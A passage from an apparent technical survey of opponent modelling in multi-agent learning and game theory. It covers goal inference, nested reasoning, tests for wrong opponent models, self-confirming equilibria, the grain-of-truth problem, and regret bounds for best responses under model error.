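Even during training, a designer may have no access to the opponent's observations and actions. In *Decision-making with Speculative Opponent Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2022) train the opponent model using only the agent's own observations, actions and rewards. The agent guesses the opponents' actions, acts on the guess, and adjusts the guessing network according to the return. They report better results than earlier methods in eight tasks. This training favours guesses that lead to good decisions, which may not be accurate.

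### Inferring what the opponent wants

A model of the opponent's goal can predict behaviour far ahead and in unfamiliar situations. To infer the goal, the agent may compare observed actions with a library of plans, or assume that the opponent maximises some payoff and look for the payoff that best explains its actions. As Albrecht and Stone note, most methods that recognise plans assume that the opponent doesn't know it is being watched, so a feint can mislead them. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the assumption that actions reveal intentions equally well in every environment. For example, an opponent walking down a corridor towards two piles of food doesn't reveal which pile it wants until it reaches the fork.

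Petran and Edelkamp measured when this kind of inference is worth having. Their foraging game uses two symmetric maps of 11 by 11 squares, one with five pieces of food close together and one with seven spread out behind walls. The agents see either two or five squares around them. Because the game is symmetric and the total payoff is fixed, its value to each side is half the food, 2.5 or 3.5 pieces.

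After each episode, a program labels every step with the location of the food that the opponent went on to reach, and the opponent model's network learns to predict that location from what the learner had seen. Petran and Edelkamp pre-trained the network on games between scripted agents, because otherwise the learner stopped using its output early on and never resumed. The learner then played 30,000 episodes against a "greedy" opponent, which heads for the nearest food it knows of unless it estimates that the learner is closer. A comparison agent had the same design without the predicted map. Petran and Edelkamp repeated each set-up three times from different random starts.

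The results depended heavily on how the learner estimated the value of its actions. One-step training updates each estimate from the next reward plus the learner's own estimate of future rewards. Three-step training adds up three actual rewards first, so a distant reward affects earlier estimates sooner. With three-step training on the spread-out map, the agent with the model obtained 95% to 99.9% of the game's value and the agent without it 77% to 88%. On the dense map both reached about 100%. With one-step training, the agent without the model often failed to learn properly. On the spread-out map, all three of its runs with the wider view ended at 37% to 46% of the value, and one run with the narrow view collapsed, which never happened to the agent with the model.

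Petran and Edelkamp then tested the trained agents against three opponents, with the predicted map intact and with it set to zero. These are the results on the spread-out map after three-step training, in pieces of food per game:

| Opponent | View | Score with model | Lead over agent without model | Lead with map blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (trained against) | 2 | 3.33 | +0.64 | −0.47 |
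| Greedy (trained against) | 5 | 3.50 | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Random forager (new) | 2 | 2.77 | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Random forager (new) | 5 | 2.81 | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker (new) | 2 | 2.09 | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker (new) | 5 | 2.29 | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The random forager picks a piece of food at random and goes for it. The learner had never played against it, but the opponent model had seen such foragers in pre-training. The result therefore shows that the learner's policy transfers to a new opponent, but not whether the model could predict an unfamiliar kind of behaviour. With the narrow view, the lead of 0.31 also varied between runs by as much as 0.31.

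The tracker sees the whole map and races to the food nearest the learner if it can get there first. Predicting the tracker's goal adds little because it follows from the learner's own position, which the learner already knows, whereas a forager's goal is information about the map that the learner lacks. The tracker gives up about 2.2 pieces of its own food to deny the learner about one.

Blanking the map removed the lead in five of the six rows, so after three-step training the benefit came from using the predictions during play. After one-step training, leads of 0.28 to 0.92 remained, so in that case the module had mainly made learning more stable. Some of the drop from blanking may have occurred because the learner never saw a blank map in training. The comparison is also imperfect because the predicted map summarises past observations that the other agent doesn't receive.

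A simpler aid, a map of estimated food and opponent positions, could sometimes replace the opponent model. Against the greedy opponent with the wide view, the agent with the model led the agent without it by 0.96, averaged over both training methods. When both agents also received the map, that lead fell to 0.04. With the narrow view, it fell only from 0.90 to 0.60.

### Nested reasoning

An opponent may also be modelling the agent. Level-k reasoning accounts for this by assuming that a level-0 player follows some simple rule and that a player at each higher level best-responds to the level below. The method needs few observations because most of the prediction comes from the rules of the game, but it depends on choosing the right level-0 rule and the right number of levels. If level-0 players in matching pennies show heads, a level-1 matcher also shows heads and wins. A level-2 matcher expects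 a level-1 opponent to show tails, so it shows tails and loses to a level-0 opponent, which makes overestimating the opponent as harmful here as underestimating it.

Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi's 2005 interactive POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) builds nested reasoning into a full planning method. In an ordinary POMDP, an agent holds a probability distribution over the hidden state of the world, updates it after each observation, and chooses actions by their expected return. In the interactive version, the hidden state also includes a model of the other agent, covering what that agent believes about the world and about the first agent. To predict the other agent's next action, the planner must solve that agent's decision problem, which itself contains a simpler model of the planner. This nesting continues to a fixed depth. With ten candidate models at each level,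 there are a thousand models at the third level. The planner must also know what the other agent can observe.

*Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) builds the levels by simulation. The agent first learns how the environment works and fits a level-0 network to the opponent's observed actions. It then simulates play between itself and the opponent, searches for the opponent's best replies, and trains a copy of the network on them to get level 1. Repeating the process gives higher levels. During play, the agent uses Bayes' rule to raise the weight of whichever level best predicted the opponent's recent actions, and responds to the weighted mixture.

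The method was tested in a football duel, with the agent as goalkeeper, and in Triangle Game, a two-player zero-sum game in which the agent's scores were mostly negative. Some opponents were fixed, some learned, and some themselves predicted the agent's moves. In the last row of each half of the table, the agent receives the opponent's true actions instead of predictions.

| Opponent model | Fixed | Learning | Predicting |
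|---|---|---|---|
| Football win rate, level 0 only | 59.4% | 48.8% | 55.7% |
| Football win rate, all levels | 59.5% | 51.3% | 64.2% |
| Football win rate, true actions | 59.8% | 52.0% | 67.5% |
| Triangle Game score, level 0 only | −1.14 | −3.23 | −7.10 |
| Triangle Game score, all levels | −1.19 | −1.66 | −2.75 |
| Triangle Game score, true actions | 0.96 | −0.11 | 0.82 |

Nesting helped most against opponents that were also predicting, and did not help against fixed opponents. These gains came from a small improvement in accuracy. In Triangle Game, the average prediction error against predicting opponents fell by only about 5%, so average error evidently doesn't reflect which predictions matter for the agent's choices. Against predicting opponents, the weighted mixture of levels beat every single level alone, while weighting all levels equally gave middling results.

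### Adapting from the record of play

A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, can take the whole record of play as input and change its behaviour as the record grows, without further training, which is called adaptation in context. This shifts the work of learning to before play, when the network must train on many opponents and good replies to them.

*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) builds a model of the opponent from observed play in Leduc hold'em. At each decision, its network receives the cards it can see, the betting, and the rates at which the opponent has folded, called and raised so far in five kinds of situation. In the first training phase, the network learned to predict the opponent while playing close to equilibrium. In the second, it learned to imitate best responses, more strongly against weaker opponents. This required computing an exact best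 response to each of 50 practice opponents, which is feasible only in a small game.

Against 12 new opponents with fixed strategies, StratFormer earned on average 0.106 big blinds a hand more than equilibrium play (a big blind is a standard unit of stakes in poker). Most of that came from a gain of 0.821 against one wildly aggressive opponent; without that opponent, the average is 0.04. Against an equilibrium player, it did 0.05 worse than equilibrium play. Its worst result was a loss of 0.171 against a player who calls slightly too often and rarely folds. Caen and colleagues think it bluffed too much, which gains little against such a player. StratFormer received the opponent's calling rate as an input, so the problem looks more like a poor response than a lack of information.

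Results with unfamiliar partners are worse. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, trained transformers on about 150 million steps of play with 80 partners in a simulated kitchen, then paired them with scripted partners of four new kinds. One training method had the network imitate complete learning histories, from clumsy to skilled, in the hope that it would learn how to improve. The other taught it to predict the best action from past play. In familiar kitchens, the first method averaged 8.1 and the second 7.4, the same as an agent that acted at random. In new kitchens, they averaged 2.6 and 6.9, while the random agent averaged 8.0.

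Scores did not rise over 100 episodes with the same partner. Larger networks, longer records and information about the partner's actions made no consistent difference. Jing and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned one average way of playing and did not identify the partner. But the averages understate the differences between methods, because in several kitchens the most capable partner scored 40 regardless of who it played with, and the least capable scored nothing. In one kitchen where the choice of agent mattered, the two trained networks averaged 5.5 and 9.1, while random play scored 0.2.

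An off-the-shelf language model can also simulate an opponent. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), the model is given transcripts of earlier negotiations and plays the opponent, so that the agent can predict the opponent's next offer. The simulated opponent reflects average past behaviour, so the method assumes, as fictitious play does, that the opponent is stationary.

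### How accurate a model has to be

Goodman and Lucas tested this directly by giving a planning program deliberately wrong models. In their simple real-time strategy game, Ground War, two armies fight over a network of 8 to 10 nodes. The scripted opponents differ mainly in how large an advantage they must have before they attack.

The experiments used two planners, each with 50 simulations per decision. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible futures and runs most of its simulations on the branches that have given good results so far. Rolling horizon evolution starts with a plan of up to four moves, changes it at random, and keeps the change if the simulated result improves. Without an opponent model, both planners simulate an enemy that gives no new orders.

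In one experiment the real opponent attacked only when it outnumbered the enemy ten to one, while the assumed threshold ranged from one to ten. Rolling horizon evolution did better with a model than without only when the assumed threshold was nine or ten. Tree search did better with any of the models. A tournament with 500 games per pairing shows both planners against a bold opponent, which attacks at three to one, and a cautious one, which waits for ten to one:

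| Model used | Evolution against bold | Evolution against cautious | Tree search against bold | Tree search against cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 53.2% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
| Bold | 65.4% | 48.0% | 63.4% | 51.8% |
| Cautious | 55.0% | 57.0% | 52.2% | 56.6% |

For rolling horizon evolution, the right model added 2.6 or 3.8 percentage points and the wrong one subtracted 5.2 or 7.8. If these were the only two opponents, a model would have to be right roughly two-thirds of the time to be worth using. With 500 games per pairing, gains of this size could be due to chance, though the larger experiment also found that an accurate model helps. For tree search, the right model added 7 to 10 points and the wrong one made little difference.

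Against the whole field, which included other planners, rolling horizon evolution won 57.0% of its games with no opponent model and at most 53.9% with one. Tree search won 53.4% with no model, about 52% with a scripted one, and 54.5% when the opponent was modelled as another tree search. Goodman and Lucas suspected that a wrong model harms rolling horizon evolution more because it divides its search evenly among all four planned moves, and so relies on predictions further ahead. Cutting the plan to a single move reduced the harm but did not eliminate it.

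## Finding out whether the model is wrong

Goodman and Lucas knew which of their models were wrong because they had written the opponents themselves. An agent in mid-game has to judge its model from the record of play. It can't tell from its belief over types whether the model is wrong, because Bayes' rule only compares the types with one another.

### A belief that omits the truth

Suppose the matcher in matching pennies considers two types, equally likely at first. One shows heads 70% of the time and the other 10%. The opponent actually shows heads 45% of the time, so neither type is right. Each heads multiplies the odds on the 70% type by 7 (0.7 divided by 0.1), and each tails divides them by 3 (0.9 divided by 0.3). If heads come up at exactly the true rate, this happens:

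| Rounds | Heads seen | Heads expected from 70% type | Belief in 70% type | Chance that a 70% type shows so few heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 14 | 99.6% | 1.7% |
| 40 | 18 | 28 | 99.998% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 45 | 70 | Almost 100% | 0.00002% |

The 100 rounds make the matcher almost certain of the 70% type, yet they are also very strong evidence against it. The type predicts 70 heads, and the actual count of 45 is about five and a half standard deviations lower. The posterior doesn't show this because Bayes' rule divides by the total probability of the data under all the listed types, so the fact that every type predicted poorly cancels out.

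The Kullback–Leibler divergence shows which type will win. It measures how quickly evidence builds up against a type, compared with the truth. For a type that shows heads at rate q, it is

D = 0.45 × ln(0.45 / q) + 0.55 × ln(0.55 / (1 − q))

The divergence is about 0.13 nats (units of natural logarithm) per round for the 70% type and 0.41 for the 10% type. The log odds in favour of the 70% type therefore grow by about 0.27 per round on average. The belief converges on the type with the smaller divergence, however large that divergence is.

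Once the belief has settled, the matcher always plays heads. It expects to gain 0.4 a round but loses 0.1, while tails would have gained 0.1, so its model regret is 0.2. The matcher makes the same mistake whenever the opponent's true rate of heads is between about 36% and 50%. Outside that range, the belief may still settle on a wrong type, but it leads to the right reply.

One remedy is to include a type that learns. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, suggest adding an opponent-modelling method to the list, so that the belief can shift towards it as it becomes accurate. For example, a third type could predict heads at roughly the rate seen so far, starting from one imaginary heads and one imaginary tails. After 100 rounds with 45 heads, the results are about 86,000 times as likely under this type as under the 70% type. Even if the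 matcher gave it only a 1% chance at the start, it now dominates the belief. But it can still be wrong in ways that counting can't fix, such as against the opponent that alternates between tails and heads.

### When beliefs over types become correct

Albrecht and colleagues also study beliefs over types when each opponent's true type is on the agent's list. They assume that each opponent keeps a single type throughout, that the agent gives every type on its list a positive initial probability, and that it updates by the ordinary Bayes' rule, which multiplies together the probabilities of all observed actions. Under these assumptions, the agent's predictions of all future play become arbitrarily accurate. The result covers opponents that learn, because a type can depend on the entire history. The proof treats changes in the state of the game as the moves of an extra player, so that a theorem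 from Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) applies.

An agent can predict its opponent correctly without knowing the opponent's type. In one of their examples, the opponent cooperates as long as the agent does. After the agent defects, one type has a 10% chance of starting to defect forever, and the other has a 50% chance. If the opponent starts defecting after the agent's first defection, the odds become 5 to 1 in favour of the 50% type. Both types behave identically from then on, so the agent predicts every later move correctly but learns nothing more about which type it faces.

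The guarantee fails if the opponent changes type during the game. Suppose the opponent draws a type afresh each round, either "always A" or "always B". Once it has played both actions, the product of the action probabilities is zero for both types, so the belief is undefined. Adding the probabilities instead of multiplying them avoids this problem but causes errors in other cases. If the opponent always plays A and the list also contains a type that plays A half the time, the sums grow in the ratio 2 to 1. The belief in the right type therefore stays at two thirds, whereas multiplying would make it converge to certainty. Albrecht and colleagues prove that the additive rule converges to the right probabilities if, in the long run, the types neither overlap in their actions nor randomise.

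The probabilities an agent initially assigns to opponent types can matter even when the opponent's true type is among those the agent considers. They influence the agent's first moves, and an opponent that reacts to those moves may play the rest of the game differently. In experiments with repeated two-player games, agents got consistently higher payoffs when they initially gave more probability to types they could earn a lot against than when they started with equal probabilities.

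An agent can also complete its task with wrong types. In another example, an opponent alternates L, R, L, R, and the agent must choose the same action as the opponent once. The agent considers two types, "always R" and "L, R, R, repeated". Each is wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict R in the second round, so the agent succeeds by then however it weighs them. If its only type is "R, L, repeated", it expects to succeed in every round but always chooses the wrong action.

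Albrecht and colleagues give a general condition under which wrong types are good enough for an agent to complete its task. They compare the agent with an ideal version that always knows the true types. Suppose one can group the states of the game so that finished and unfinished states are never in the same group, and so that both versions move from any group to any other with the same probability. A single diagram of the groups then describes both versions, so they have the same chance of finishing the task by any deadline, even if they use different actions. However, computing the ideal version's moves requires knowing the opponents' real behaviour. A designer can run this check in advance against opponents that seem plausible, but an agent facing unknown opponents needs another kind of test.

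### Testing a model against the record

Counting heads revealed the matcher's error because the model predicted the same rate of heads in every round. Total counts are a weak check on the many models whose predicted probabilities change from round to round. For example, a model that gives heads a probability of one half in every round would pass this check against the alternating opponent, which plays heads half the time.

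Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, developed a more general test. In each round, the agent records the probabilities its model gave to each action and draws an artificial action from them to compare with the real one. If the model is right, the real and artificial histories come from the same source, so any fair scoring method should give them similar scores. The agent also draws further artificial histories, typically 50, to see how much such scores differ by chance. It fits a bell curve, which may be skewed, to these differences and rejects the model if the curve's height at the real difference is less than 1% of its peak. If the curve is symmetrical, a correct model would be rejected by chance in about one in 400 checks.

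The designer chooses the scores. One score in the paper divides the predicted probability of the action taken by the predicted probability of the most likely action, then averages the result over rounds. Under the 70% model, heads scores 1 and tails scores 0.43. An opponent that really played heads 70% of the time would average 0.83, while the one that plays heads 45% of the time averages 0.69. A second score measures the difference between the predicted probability of the observed action and that of an action drawn from the model. The third compares the overall frequencies of actions with the model's average prediction.

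Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tried the test on opponents whose action probabilities were random, changed every round and did not depend on the agent. For each setting they simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 rounds, half of them with a correct model. With most combinations of scores, the test was right in close to 100% of rounds, whether the opponent had 2, 10 or 20 actions. With only 10 artificial histories, accuracy still averaged 90%. The frequency score on its own was very bad at detecting wrong models, because the action frequencies of all these opponents even out in the long run. Each check took less than 10 milliseconds.

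None of the three scores would show that a fair-coin model is wrong about the alternating opponent. The first two give every action the maximum score when all actions are equally likely, and the third uses only totals. A designer could add a score for how often the opponent repeats its previous action, since a fair coin would repeat about half the time and the alternating opponent never does. But choosing such a score requires some idea of what the error might look like.

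In a second set of experiments, which used 78 games with two actions per player, the opponents adapted to the agent. The test still accepted correct models reliably, but its results on wrong models were mixed, and changing the scores did not help. Some opponents followed decision trees that branched on the agent's past actions, and the agent might never play the actions that led to the branch where the model was wrong. When the agent chose actions at random, the test detected many more wrong models, especially of these trees. Accuracy stayed relatively low for opponents controlled by neural networks, partly because two different networks can choose actions with almost the same probabilities, though mistaking one such network for the other should rarely do much harm to the agent's results.

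An agent that rejects its model can build another, fall back on the policy with the best worst-case outcome, or switch strategy when a confidence interval rules the model out. It shouldn't do so at the first rejection, because an agent that checks every round may eventually reject a correct model by chance. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest acting when the test rejects a model persistently.

### Errors that play never reveals

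A model can also be wrong about how the opponent would act in a situation that never arises, and testing the model against the record of play cannot reveal that error. For example, in a simple trust game, the agent first decides whether to stay out or trust the opponent. If the agent trusts, the opponent then decides whether to share.

| Agent | Opponent | Agent gets | Opponent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
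| Stays out | No move | 1 | 1 |
| Trusts | Shares | 3 | 3 |
| Trusts | Keeps | 0 | 2 |

The opponent would always share, since sharing gives it 3 rather than 2. But the agent assigns this a probability of only 20%, so it expects 0.6 from trusting and stays out. It correctly predicts everything it observes, earns 1 a round and has a model regret of 2.

Fudenberg and Levine (1993) called this situation a self-confirming equilibrium. Each player best-responds to its beliefs, which are correct about everything that happens in play but may be wrong about what would happen otherwise. In this case the players are not in a Nash equilibrium, because the opponent is willing to share and the agent would earn more by trusting it than by staying out.

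Whether the agent ever discovers its error depends on what its 20% estimate means. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that the opponent always shares and an 80% chance that it always keeps, one trial would show which is true. Over n rounds, trusting once and then choosing based on the result has an expected total payoff of 0.2 × 3n + 0.8 × (n − 1), or 1.4n − 0.8, compared with n for staying out, so a trial is worthwhile when at least three rounds remain. But if the agent is certain that the opponent chooses afresh each round, sharing 20% of the time, it expects to learn nothing from a trial and never makes one. An agent that considers only the current round doesn't try either.

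Information about the opponent's payoffs can help without any trial. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) narrows the set of self-confirming equilibria by letting players use such information. An agent that knows the payoffs in the table, and believes that the opponent responds to them sensibly, can work out that the opponent will share. Trials are also sometimes dangerous, because a single defection against the opponent that may turn hostile forever can lose the agent more payoff than the knowledge would gain it.

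The matcher with the 70% type, by contrast, does have evidence against its model in its record. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) covers both situations. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, every player best-responds to its belief, which is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth among those it considers possible. If the beliefs each player considers possible include the truth, the definition covers Nash and self-confirming equilibrium as special cases. The learning argument behind the definition extends the calculation for the 70% and 10% types, in which the odds drift steadily towards the better-fitting type.

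Which model fits best can depend on the player's own actions, because they affect the data it collects. Suppose the opponent shows heads 45% of the time against a matcher that keeps playing heads, but only 20% of the time against one that keeps playing tails. The matcher still considers only the 70% and 10% types, and assumes that its own play doesn't affect the opponent. If it plays heads, it sees 45% heads, settles on the 70% type and goes on playing heads, losing 0.1 a round. If it plays tails, it sees 20% heads, settles on the 10% type and goes on playing tails, gaining 0.6 a round. A few early rounds may decide which of these happens. A test of frequencies would reveal the error in either case, although in the second the matcher is already making the better choice.

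### When both sides learn

So far the opponent's policy has been given in advance. If both players form beliefs about each other and best-respond to them, each player's policy depends on what it expects of the other. Adding the opponent's true policy to the list of candidate models then becomes much harder, because that policy includes the opponent's response to a player who is using the list.

Kalai and Lehrer found that players' predictions of one another become accurate if each player gives some positive probability, however small, to the policies the others are really using. This condition is called the "grain of truth", though a slightly weaker one is enough, namely that players never give zero probability to an event that can really happen. The result also assumes that the players repeat a known game indefinitely, see all of one another's actions, know their own payoffs and maximise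 their expected payoff, with later rounds given less weight. Under these assumptions, play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing policy.

Predictions improve because a player that gives the true policies some initial probability can make only a limited total error. If that probability is w, the probability the player assigns to any history is at least w times the true one. The expected total of its prediction errors over all rounds, measured as divergences, is therefore at most ln(1/w). With w at 1%, the limit is 4.6 nats, which an error as large as the matcher's 0.13 nats a round would reach in about 34 rounds. The matcher's own errors have no limit because it gave the true policies no probability. Once all players predict well, each is best-responding to something close to what the others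 are doing, which is nearly the definition of equilibrium.

The conclusion is only about the course of play, so the agent may still be wrong about actions it hasn't tried. In the trust game, the agent also stays out forever in a Nash equilibrium where the opponent would keep everything. An observer couldn't tell that equilibrium from a case where the agent mistakenly distrusts a generous opponent.

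Some sets of policies do satisfy the condition. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy in the set cooperates until a chosen round, which can be never, or until anyone defects, and then defects forever. After a defection, all the policies defect, so the best reply is to defect too. Before that, a player only has to decide when to defect first, and every choice gives a policy in the set. But the set excludes tit-for-tat and almost every other policy an opponent might use.

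### Why a grain of truth is hard to find

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) showed that a long and varied list of possible opponents can still exclude the actual one. If players optimise against beliefs that are diverse in a sense Nachbar calls neutrality, then in many repeated games each player chooses a policy that the other was certain it would not use.

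In matching pennies, suppose the matcher's policy is deterministic and is on the opponent's list of possible matchers. If the two lists are equally varied, the matcher's list of possible opponents should include the same policy with heads and tails swapped. An opponent following the swapped policy shows the opposite side from the matcher every round, and so always wins. But the matcher is supposed to be able to learn to predict anyone on its list, and it would win if it predicted this opponent. The matcher's policy therefore can't have been on the opponent's list.

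Simple beliefs have the same problem. Suppose each player thinks the other tosses a coin with an unknown bias. Each estimates that bias, and the estimate almost never falls exactly where heads and tails are equally good replies. Each player therefore plays heads for certain in some rounds and tails for certain in others instead of tossing a coin, and neither has considered an opponent that behaves this way.

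Nachbar's later work extends the result to more beliefs and games. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that the result's learning requirement is too strong, because to converge to equilibrium players need to learn only the policies that optimal opponents would use, not every policy on the list. Norman shows that players can meet this weaker requirement in many of the games that Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games, in which players want to match each other's choices.

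*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) shows that when players are unsure of one another's payoffs, at least one player in some games, including ones like matching pennies, never learns to predict the other, and play never settles near a Nash equilibrium. The result does not restrict the players' beliefs, learning rules or concern for the future. It assumes that before the first round, chance adds a small private amount to each payoff, drawn from a continuous range. The players know how these amounts are distributed but see only their own.

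The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. Such a player would randomise only if its prediction made the two actions exactly equal in value. If a win on heads is worth 1.001 to the matcher and a win on tails is worth 1, a matcher that expects a fair coin plays heads every time. After any number of rounds, there are finitely many possible histories and so finitely many predictions. If a payoff is drawn from a continuous range, the chance that any of these predictions produces an exact tie is zero. Both players therefore choose heads or tails with certainty. If both predicted well, each would be almost certain of the other's action, and the one about to lose would change its own.

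Foster and Young say a player predicts well if the average squared error of its forecasts shrinks to zero, so occasional bad forecasts don't matter. They also note that the overall frequencies of heads and tails can still approach equilibrium, as they do in fictitious play.

### Policies that can reason about themselves

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs a very large set of policies that contains best replies to beliefs about opponents who use policies from the same set. The obstacle to constructing such a set is infinite regress, because a program that predicts its opponent by simulating it will never finish if the opponent is also simulating the program.

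Their solution gives every player access to the same reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. A player can ask whether a given program will show heads with probability above p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

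The oracle can avoid contradictions by answering randomly. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether the program is more likely to show heads, then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Any definite answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program shows heads half the time, and neither answer is wrong. The proof that such an oracle exists uses a fixed-point argument, which shows that some set of answers stays consistent after the programs react to it.

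The set of policies contains every policy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out, including every computable policy. One can list all such programs, so a player can give each one positive probability. The best reply to that belief is also in the set, because a program can query the oracle about which of two actions has the higher expected payoff and let the answer break ties. Each player therefore gives positive probability to the policy the other is using, as Kalai and Lehrer require.

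This avoids Nachbar's contradiction because the best reply can randomise. A swapped copy of a randomising policy makes its own random choices, so it cannot win every round. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply either, because it needs payoffs that vary over a continuous range, and the payoffs here have to be computable. The oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the values of heads and tails exactly equal. In repeated matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing each side about half the time.

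Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, report that it did not fully state or prove the answer to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply the proof. The 2016 paper focused on players who don't know the rules of the game. Such players may never try an action that looks dangerous, so in both papers they use Thompson sampling. Each player draws one possible world at random according to its beliefs, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then draws again. With this method, the probability that each player is close to best-responding approaches 1.

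No computer can run an exact reflective oracle. A program can approximate some of these oracles with guesses that eventually converge to the right answers, but it can't compute how close its current guess is. Wyeth and colleagues also say the assumption that all the players share the same oracle is hard to justify, though they find it more plausible for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Consistent beliefs are therefore possible in principle, but two companies that build their agents separately have no obvious way to give them such beliefs.

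In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that predicts its own actions as well as everything else. If other agents may work the same way, its own choice is evidence about theirs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent that gives simpler worlds a higher initial probability will always see some such connection, because a world with several similar agents takes less information to describe than one whose agents differ. They propose two new solution concepts for these agents, the subjective embedded equilibrium and the embedded equilibrium, and use a reflective predictor to handle the infinite regress.

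Such beliefs can change the best response. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, suppose an agent thinks the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability s. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 2s − 3 and defecting has one of −2s, so cooperating is better when s is above 75%. An ordinary opponent model treats the other player's move as independent of the agent's own, so defecting remains the best response.

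An agent can also be wrong to believe that the other player is similar to it, and play may not correct this belief. If the other player always cooperates, an agent that also cooperates in every round sees their choices match each time and never finds out what would have happened if it had defected.

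## Choosing a reply that limits the loss if the model is wrong

Even careful testing leaves some error in an opponent model, but a best response is calculated as if the model were exactly right. When the model may be wrong, an agent can instead choose a reply that gives up some expected gain to limit its possible loss.

### How fast the loss grows with the error

The total variation distance between two policies is half the sum of the differences between their action probabilities. It is 0.2 for two opponents who show heads 60% and 40% of the time. Suppose this distance is ε between the model m and the actual opponent policy o, and all payoffs lie between −1 and 1. Going from m to o shifts a probability of ε from some actions to others, and each shift changes the agent's payoff by at most 2. The expected payoff of any policy therefore changes by at most 2ε, which gives

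u(BR(m), o) ≥ u(BR(m), m) − 2ε ≥ u(BR(o), m) − 2ε ≥ u(BR(o), o) − 4ε

The middle step holds because nothing earns more against m than BR(m). The model regret is therefore at most 4ε.

In matching pennies, a matcher who predicts 60% heads when the opponent plays 40% heads has a regret of 0.4, half the bound of 0.8. If the matcher predicted 50.1% heads instead, the regret would still be 0.4, but the bound would be 0.404. The regret is close to the bound when the model is just on the wrong side of the point where the best response switches.

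With a similar argument, *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* shows that an agent whose model is slightly off does only slightly worse, even if it plays a full best response. But the model may be far off. A poker player may start very cautiously on purpose, then turn aggressive once the agent has begun to exploit the caution. The same can happen unplanned, if a player who has had bad cards notices that they look cautious and takes advantage of it. The result also doesn't limit the agent's own exploitability, which can be high even when the model is perfect.

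Errors can build up over a longer game. Suppose it lasts T rounds, and in every situation the model is within ε of the opponent's policy. One mispredicted move can change everything that follows, for instance if the opponent turns hostile for good. By round t, the chance that play has departed from the prediction is at most tε, so that round's expected payoff is off by at most 2tε. Adding up the rounds and doubling, as before, gives

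total regret ≤ 2εT(T + 1)

With an error of 1%, the limit on the loss over ten rounds is 2.2, compared with a largest possible loss of 20. Over 100 rounds the limit is 202, which is more than the agent could lose, so it gives no guarantee. If one round has no effect on the next, the losses only add up, and the limit over 100 rounds is 4.

In *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) prove bounds for agents that train on simulated play against several modelled opponents. The errors of the separate opponent models add up, and their contribution grows with the number of simulated steps, so one badly modelled opponent can make a long simulation inaccurate. Their method simulates opponents for fewer steps when it predicts them badly, then asks the real opponents for their actions.

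Searching for the best policy increases the loss from a wrong model, because the search tends to pick policies that the model overrates. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies models of an agent's environment, which can include opponents with fixed policies. It proves that when an agent can choose from a large enough set of policies, practically any imperfect model ranks some pair of them in the wrong order. The paper can rule out large mistakes of this kind only over a sufficiently short horizon.

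### Mixing the best response with an equilibrium policy

The simplest hedge in a zero-sum game is to play the best response to the model with probability λ in each round and an equilibrium policy otherwise. In matching pennies, a matcher whose model predicts 60% heads would then show heads with probability (1 + λ)/2. The matcher gains 0.2λ a round on average if the model is right, but its exploitability is λ, five times the gain.

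In matching pennies, no method does better than the mixture. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) compares an agent's largest possible shortfall from the best available payoff when its belief is right with its largest possible shortfall when the belief may be completely wrong. For the mixture, these are 1 − λ and 1 + λ. To keep the shortfall to 1 − λ against an opponent who always shows heads, a matcher with the right belief must show heads with probability at least (1 + λ)/2. If the opponent in fact always shows tails, the matcher earns at most −λ when it could have earned 1, a shortfall of at least 1 + λ. The paper also gives limits for one-shot games of mixed interests, but in larger games an agent can often find a better trade-off than mixing.

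### The restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, find such compromises by changing the game so that the opponent has to follow the model with probability p and plays freely otherwise. They call the agent's strategy in an equilibrium of this game a restricted Nash response. It is an ordinary equilibrium policy when p = 0 and a best response to the model when p = 1. In one of their examples, the opponent is a new version of a familiar program, and the agent expects it to play 75% of hands exactly as the old version did.

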